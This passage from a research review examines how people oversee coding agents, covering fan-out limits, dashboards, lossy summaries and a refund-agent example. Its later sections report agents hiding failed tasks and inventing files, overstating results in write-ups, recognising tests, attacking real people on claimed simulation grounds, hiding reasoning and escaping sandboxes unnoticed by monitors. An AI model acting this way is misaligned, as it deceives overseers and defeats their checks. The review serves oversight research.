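| 20 minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 40 minutes | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 80 minutes | 17 | 6.7 | 5 |

If catching up takes 15% of each run, a person can never handle eight agents, however long they run. Longer runs stop helping once the total intervention time, which includes catching up, grows in proportion to the length of the run. This happens if catching up takes 8 minutes after a 40-minute run and 18 minutes after an 80-minute run. If intervention time grows any faster, longer runs reduce the number of agents a person can handle.

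It is an open question which of these is closest to the truth for coding agents. If a run is twice as long, catching up on it could easily take more than twice as long, because later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the refund agent's edit to the invoice test makes sense only to someone who knows that the agent had already changed the rounding function. A good summary could reduce the time needed, if the person reading it can rely on it.

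### Why agents sit idle

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that Claude sessions at Anthropic spent 80% of their elapsed time waiting for human input. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck for what agents produce.

That may be true, but the time agents spend idle is poor evidence for it. An employee might run 20 agents, each of which works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of her time. One round of all 20 keeps her busy for 100 minutes, so each agent works for 20 minutes and waits for 80. A colleague might start a single agent just before a 100-minute meeting. His agent also works for 20 minutes and waits for 80, but he has given it almost no attention. The agents are idle 80% of the time in both cases, but only the first employee is overloaded.

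The result also depends on when a session counts as over. If someone gets the answer she wanted and leaves the window open while she does something else, that time may count as her agent waiting for her. The 30-minute cut-off used to count agent hours would remove the longest of these waits, but it is unclear whether the researchers also applied it to the 80% figure.

Hochstein points out that the study doesn't cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A model generates nothing while it waits, so the delay does little harm unless someone needs the result soon. Some waiting is desirable, such as when the refund agent must stop for permission before changing the invoice test. A manager who saw idle agents as waste would push people to answer faster, and the easiest way to do that is to read less.

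A better sign of overload is that employees struggle to decide which agent to answer first. One engineer complained that the agents ask for help with trivial things as urgently as with serious ones. Hochstein attributes this to the agents' poor model of what the engineer is doing and trying to achieve. When every request looks urgent, she has to open each one to find out whether it is, so each intervention takes longer.

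### The growth of managing agents

Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools to direct and monitor their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this meta-work, which includes writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing other agents' work, building dashboards and documenting how to work with agents. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

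To measure meta-work, the researchers had an automated classifier decide which of 2,000 one-line chat summaries described it. Even if they spread the sample over eight months, about 250 summaries per month, the margin of error on the 22% would be only about five points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. The classifier's mistakes are a bigger source of uncertainty, since one line often doesn't show what the work was for.

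The 22% is also a share of sessions with Claude, and the share of working time could be quite different. The figure leaves out an afternoon that a developer spends reading her agents' code without opening a session, but includes a session in which she asks Claude to build a dashboard she never looks at.

*The Missing Junior* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey, 20% of the answers about how AI had changed people's daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claudes. Dominguez reports that the number of written standing instructions for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. Such instructions let one person's judgement guide many agents at once, as Baum and colleagues recommend. The instructions need upkeep, though, because an outdated one can mislead every agent that reads it.

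Anthropic tripled in size during the year before the study and has organised its work around its own product, so other employers may see smaller changes or handle them differently. The study shows that running many agents creates a new kind of work, some of which is oversight, but not how much of the agents' work people understand.

### Do experienced users supervise better?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from customers, who use agents in more varied ways. Some interactions come from Claude Code and others from other companies' software that uses Anthropic's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

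Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had completed around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they stop checking each action in advance, let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users still monitor their agents and may have developed better instincts about when to intervene.

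The figures fit that account, but they also fit less flattering ones. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, whereas a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they don't. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, even though people are no more watchful in either mode. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

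The length of turns could matter as well. If experienced users gave Claude jobs that took twice as long, and interrupted just as often per minute, the chance of an interruption in each turn would rise from 5% to

$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

Users who reached 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Many were probably professional developers who would have interrupted an agent readily in their first week.

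People interrupt agents for many reasons besides catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32%. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

Anthropic's figures for its own staff go in the opposite direction. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as a good result, and it may well be, since a better agent needs less correction. But if a rise and a fall in interventions can both be good news, we can't use their number to judge whether supervision has improved. To find out, researchers would have to plant the same faults in the work of beginners'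 and experienced users' agents and see which group stops more of them. The existing data give some reason to believe that experienced users are still watching, but no evidence that they catch a larger share of mistakes.

Also, new users can now let an agent run without first deciding to trust it. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Auto mode is now the default on several plans, and in October 2026 Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps.

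### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can reduce the need for watching by stopping when it is unsure. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic lists the most common reasons for its stops:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
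| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval or confirmation | 11% |

An agent that asks the user to choose between two approaches can save her a lot of reading, because she can go straight to the decision that needs her. But each question also shortens the time she can leave the agent alone. Half of all turns in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds. If a developer ran several agents on tasks with turns this short, one would need her before she had finished with another. Only the longest turns leave much time for other work. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

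Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The refund agent never asked about the invoice total, because nothing in its context marked the change as doubtful.

People also seem to be less involved in harder tasks. In the software that Anthropic's customers build, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is less practical. But Anthropic could see only individual calls, so some of these companies may review the finished work without it showing in the data.

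### How developers divide their attention

Interviews can show what people are trying to do when they supervise an agent, which usage data can't. Dhanorkar and Passi recruited 17 developers to interview through professional contacts and then through people those contacts suggested. They accepted only people who used agents for work at least weekly, and 12 of the 17 used them daily. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers, partly because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality agreements.

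Some of the forms of oversight the participants described become much more work as a developer adds agents. She can write a rule about invoice tests once and apply it to ten agents as easily as to one. Reviewing plans and finished work takes time for every agent, but it can wait until she is free. Real-time monitoring is the hardest to extend to more agents, because two can go wrong in the same minute while she is looking at a third.

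Dhanorkar and Passi found that developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. In terms of fan-out, trusting the tests might cut an intervention from ten minutes to a few seconds, so this shortcut becomes more tempting with every agent a developer adds. The shortcut is reasonable if the tests are thorough and the agent can't change them. The interviews don't measure how often such shortcuts let mistakes through, since the researchers relied on what developers told and showed them. They also chose experienced people at well-resourced companies and expect others to find oversight harder.

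For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once. They most commonly ran three sessions at a time, and the most each person had tried was usually between three and eight. One person had delegated small, separate fixes to 20 cloud sessions. By the fan-out formula, someone who can manage at most three agents can leave each alone for about twice as long as she spends on it.

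They mostly started a second agent because they didn't want to wait for the first. One of them, who ran five or six at a time, was almost always answering questions or redirecting an agent, and compared this to coding full-time again. Others missed agents that had stalled or needed input, forgot which session was working on which feature, or struggled to resume work after an interruption. They tried to keep track with extra monitors, text files and home-made dashboards, but these workarounds often failed.

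### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to replace these improvised methods and to work alongside the coding agents that developers already use. Before the agents start, a planning screen helps the developer divide the work and shows which tasks depend on others, so that two agents don't edit the same code at once. A logger then records what each agent does. A dashboard shows the state of all the agents at a glance, flags those that need the developer's attention and summarises their work so that she can catch up quickly.

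Sixteen developers tested ParallelPilot by doing matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets (small, separate pieces of work) at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. They reported spending less effort keeping track, switching between tasks less, and having better situation awareness. Fourteen of the 16 preferred ParallelPilot to their usual set-up.

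The tool therefore improved performance, at least on short tasks. The evidence that it improved awareness is weaker because it comes from the participants' own ratings, and people judge their own awareness badly. The gain in speed doesn't show that awareness improved either, since air traffic controllers in earlier research sometimes performed better with automation while knowing less about the situation. Kaber and Endsley's method of freezing the screen and asking questions would have tested awareness better.

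Participants' sense of control did not improve significantly, nor did their sense of whether they had successfully redirected an agent. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the dashboard does much less to help a developer judge whether the code is right than to help her find the agent that needs attention and remember what it was doing, which saves some of the time she spends catching up.

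Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. A dashboard that highlights the right agent may not be enough if the developer only glances at that agent's work.

With ParallelPilot, the refund developer could have run two other jobs during the same hour and known immediately when the refund agent finished. She would probably have closed the ticket sooner, which would count as higher throughput in a study like this one. Long and colleagues recommend that future tools let developers get quickly from the overview to the code, but a summary that correctly reports that all tests pass wouldn't give the refund developer a reason to look at the code.

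## Do agents' own accounts show people what happened?

Besides the refund agent's two-sentence report, the developer could have read the full trace that the software recorded. The agent may also have written a plan, put its reasoning into words as it worked, and left notes for later jobs. These records differ in what they leave out and how long they take to read.

### Five things to read

Suppose each of the 180 steps in the refund job added 50 words of stated reasoning and 300 words of commands and results. At 250 words a minute, the developer would need these times:

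| What she reads | Time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 4 hours 12 minutes | Reasons the model never wrote down, anything the agent didn't look at, and any sign of which line matters |
| Stated reasoning | 36 minutes | Whatever influenced the model without appearing in the text |
| Plan (200 words) | Under a minute | Everything the agent decided later, including the edit to the invoice test |
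| Stored notes (300 words) | About a minute | Events the agent didn't expect to need again |
| Final report (two sentences) | A few seconds | The changed invoice total |

Reading the trace would take four times as long as the job did. She still might not learn what happened, because part of the record an interface displays is the agent's own description of its actions. In their first study of Magentic-UI, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched a participant order a pizza with garlic puffs and fries. According to the log, three items were in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. A log also doesn't record what the agent failed to do. When the same agent collected tuna recipes, most of its errors came from not scrolling to a relevant part of the page.

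Watching the agent live isn't a reliable substitute. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a cart, and couldn't accurately recall what the agent had done. One thought that a text version of the web page, which the agent used to navigate, was the agent's reasoning.

Real reasoning text can mislead too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which a model's stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven its actions. Models can also do more and more work without writing it down. The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models in the tests was about 6 minutes. Recent models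 were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

An agent's reasoning is still useful for checking its outputs. In sabotage tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than an earlier Claude model to give outputs that were misleading when compared with its reasoning. Someone who read only the outputs could not have made that comparison.

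### How one fact disappears

In a larger version of the refund job, the lead agent might hand the invoice tests to a sub-agent. The sub-agent changes the expected total in one test from €53.98 to €53.97, and this fact then passes through three rewritings:

1. The sub-agent's trace contains the edit, with both numbers.
2. The sub-agent sends the lead agent a summary: "Updated one expected value to match the new rounding. All invoice tests pass."
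3. The lead agent's window fills up, and compaction shortens this to "Rounding fixed, invoice tests pass."
4. The lead agent tells the developer that the refund bug is gone and all tests pass.

All of these statements are true. A developer who saw the sub-agent's summary might ask which value had changed, but the later versions would give her no reason to. If she asks the lead agent anyway, it can answer correctly only by checking the sub-agent's log or the code, because the number is no longer in its context.

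If each of the three rewritings kept a given detail 80% of the time, the detail would reach the developer with probability $0.8^3$, or about 51%. The real chance for this detail is probably lower, because summaries include what seems useful for the task, and a change that made the tests pass looks like a solved problem at every stage.

Nobody seems to have measured how often facts get lost between an agent's work and its report. The closest evidence, such as the context collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed, is about what agents write for themselves. But users have noticed the gap, and a software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said "you can't really perceive" what sub-agents do or the instructions they follow.

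### What the agent needs and what its overseer needs

Zhang and colleagues favour long, detailed contexts for models but say people often benefit from concise generalisation. They tested only models, but if they are roughly right, the context that helps an agent most will be hard for its overseer to read.

Shortening an agent's account wouldn't be enough to show a person what happened. Zhang and colleagues describe a "brevity bias" in systems that optimise instructions. In one study they cite, such a system kept producing versions of "Create unit tests to ensure methods behave as expected". That instruction is quick to read, but without specifics it is of little use to a person or a model.

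The two readers also need different specifics. To continue the refund job, the agent needs file paths, the name of the rounding function and the error message from its last attempt. The developer needs to know about any changes she wouldn't have expected. A summary that is excellent for the agent can omit the invoice total, which matters a great deal to her but hardly at all to an agent whose tests now pass. A team could have software keep one complete log and produce from it both a working context for the agent and an account of the consequences for the developer. That account would need its own test of quality, since the agent's success at its next task wouldn't show whether she had understood the last one.

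Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found the same difficulty when they studied people. Step-by-step lists detailed enough to expose errors overwhelmed participants, while summaries of the overall process hid mistakes in carrying it out.

### Reports that hide failures

So far the agent's report has been incomplete but true. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents admit it when they can't do what a user asked. They gave agents built on 11 models 200 tasks and sabotaged each one, for example by disabling the tool that opens files. They speak of "agentic upward deception" when

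$$\Phi(R, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

where $g$ is the user's goal, $R$ is the final report, $\tau$ is the trace, and $\Phi$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In other words, the user reads about a success and the trace records a failure. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

| What went wrong | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It couldn't open the file | Answered without mentioning this | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
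| The file didn't contain the answer | Answered without mentioning this | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| It couldn't open the file, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| It had no download tool | Didn't report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download didn't exist | Didn't report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

When the file to download didn't exist, the agents invented one and saved it on the user's computer in 45% of cases. Some then analysed the invented file as if it were the real one. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested, but the standard was lenient, since an agent counted as honest if its report or the invented file contained any hint that the content wasn't real.

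These percentages apply only to jobs that have already gone wrong. If 5% of ordinary jobs ran into such a problem and agents hid 60% of those failures, a user would receive 98 reports of success for every 100 jobs and couldn't easily tell which three were false. Most of the models tested are also more than a year old. Guo and colleagues link GPT-5's perfect record on nonexistent files to training against deception, so newer models may well be more honest. But GPT-5 failed to report a missing download tool 72.5% of the time, which suggests that such training can work for one kind of failure and miss a very similar one.

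Users can make hidden failures more common by requiring answers in a fixed format, such as multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and by 22.5 and 35 percentage points for two others. An agent that may reply only with A, B, C or D can't report that a file wouldn't open. Telling agents not to guess and to report problems also helped, cutting the share of hidden failures on file-reading tasks from 64% to 25% for the DeepSeek model and from 83% to 50% for Kimi K2.

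The refund report would pass this test because the agent did what the developer asked and the trace would count as a success. The definition covers hidden failures but not harmful side effects of a successful job, so an agent with a perfect score could still leave out the invoice total.

### Research write-ups that overstate results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test of newer models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training, and Fable's technique didn't help.

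The agents' write-ups gave a better impression of their work than the transcripts did. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can raise the best score by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about one and a half standard deviations above the average, even if the method is useless. According to the transcripts, both agents recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

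Both agents also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or built on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence for accuracy might therefore have found nothing wrong.

This was a single research problem with very few attempts, so it can't show how often agents exaggerate. But it shows that capable recent models can omit the fact that matters most for judging their work, and that an expert can find the omission by reading the transcript. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which Owen and Bye think reduces the value of delegating research to an agent.

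### What users can reconstruct afterwards

Most people who use agents aren't experts with time to read transcripts. For *What Did It Actually Do?*, Peng and Li (2026) interviewed 16 people, from beginners to experienced developers, about OpenClaw and similar agents that operate a computer. Twelve knew that add-ons for these agents could be risky but had no concrete idea what an add-on could do. Participants often weren't sure they could tell what an agent had changed, or that removing it would remove everything it had installed. They wanted an account of the agent's actions afterwards as well as warnings beforehand.

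Peng and Li then designed AgentTrace, an interface that arranges a finished job into a timeline, the files and services the agent touched, the permissions it used, what prompted each action, and the changes that remain. Twelve other people reviewed three jobs with this interface and with an ordinary chat summary plus a simple log:

| Measure | Summary and simple log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
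| Risky actions found, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Score for planning a clean-up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

People given the summary usually understood that the job had succeeded but not what else had changed. They noticed obvious steps, such as installing a package, but missed less obvious ones, such as leaving a program running in the background.

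The improvement is large for such a small study, but the test favoured AgentTrace. Many of the questions asked about lasting changes and which files the agent had touched, and the interface displays both in their own panels. The researchers had also prepared the records, so participants never faced an incorrect log like the one for the pizza order. Participants still missed about one risky action in four while feeling much more confident. Peng and Li regard the added confidence as better-calibrated trust, but that measure came from participants' own ratings. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had found that a better interface made people more confident even in their wrong answers.

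### When an agent suspects a test

An employer who can't rely on an agent's reports could test the agent before giving it real work. But the test is informative only if the agent behaves the same way during real work, and the agent's context may contain clues that it is being tested, such as invented company names or a suspiciously easy chance to misbehave.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. Almost all the evidence from this test therefore comes from runs in which the model had considered that it might be being tested. If there were 500 runs, only 20 would be without that suspicion. Even if the model behaved well in all 20, its rate of misbehaviour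 in such runs could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, and those 20 runs might be unusual in other ways.

The 96% doesn't show that the model was pretending to be good, or that it would behave worse in real use. The model can also consider a possibility without concluding that it is true. To interpret the figure, we would need to know how often the model considers the same thing during ordinary work. If it does so in 90% of real jobs, the remark is mostly a habit, and tests resemble real use more than the figure suggests. If it does so in 1%, the model can tell the two apart very well. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for four earlier models in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examining both their tendency and their ability to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

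A model may also suspect that it is being tested without saying so in its text. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, researchers who examined Mythos's internal workings found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without any sign in its written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealing such awareness. The 96% could therefore be an underestimate, and a low figure for a future model wouldn't be reassuring by itself.

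A model can also be wrong about being tested. In the security exercise of July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents where agents acted against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such incidents in nine of the model's 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

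That last result makes it hard to accept the model's stated reason without question. A supervisor reading "these people are part of the exercise" might have taken it for an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in such a test deserves less weight. The online shop therefore has reason to rely more on random checks of real refunds the agent has already paid than on tests with invented customers.

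### Checking reports against a record

Software can record what an agent did without relying on the agent's own account. At the shop, a short program could compare the code before and after each job and add a line to every report, such as "One expected invoice total changed from €53.98 to €53.97." The agent couldn't leave that line out, and the developer could read it in a few seconds.

The Epoch transcripts and Peng and Li's experiment both support this remedy, since people learned things from a detailed record that they had missed in a summary. But the Epoch transcripts were read by experts, and Peng and Li had already organised the record used in their experiment. No published trial seems to have shown that people make better decisions when software automatically checks agents' reports against logs. The judge in Guo and colleagues' study came close, but it started with information about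 what the researchers had broken.

Someone also had to choose what the shop's program reports. They chose changes to expected totals, but the next problem may be in a file that nobody thought of. If the program reported every changed line, the developer would again have to read most of the trace.

### Evidence from outside the agent

The participant with the missing side dish needed to look at the cart rather than a better log. The shop, which compares invoices with its accounts every night, would also find the missing cents whatever the agent had written. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

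Giving reviewers independent evidence is probably the strongest remedy, because it works against honest omissions, mistaken logs and deliberate concealment. But the support for it is indirect. The child-welfare workers who corrected a faulty risk score had the original phone calls and records, and UK AISI's security team discovered its incident from unusual network traffic. Neither case compares reviewers who have independent evidence with similar reviewers who have only an agent's report, and no such experiment on agents seems to exist.

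The agent also must not be able to change the evidence. The invoice test was an independent check until the agent edited it. A nightly comparison is harder for the agent to interfere with if it runs on a separate system, with permissions the agent lacks. But it is also slower, so money paid to the wrong person may be gone before the comparison runs.

### Second models and editable notes

A second model could read the whole trace and write the account for the developer. It would not be describing its own work, and it can read 63,000 words far faster than she can. Some practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* already use other agents to double-check work, and 62.6% of its survey respondents doubted actions that agents claimed to be taking. But there seems to be no study of whether people understand an agent's work better from a second model's summary than from the agent's own.

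Research on monitors, which look for misbehaviour instead of summarising, gives some idea of how much a second reader might miss. UK AISI checked its automated monitor for cheating in evaluations against examples that people had identified, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In AISI's December tests, 凤凰网科技 reports, a monitor was shown a model's actions but not its reasoning while the model tried to escape a simulated sandbox. In the least protected version, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in roughly 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

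In these cases, a pre-release model with its safeguards off was trying to break out, so a monitor might be better at catching ordinary omissions. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A second model can also share the first one's blind spots.

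A person who can edit an agent's notes can correct its later jobs, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Taylor and Krishna tested whether such people know more about the agent's work. A fair test would be to plant a few false or harmful entries in a playbook of realistic length and count how many its owner finds. Even an owner who found them all would know only what the agent was going to do next time, and would have to check the invoices to find out which were already wrong.
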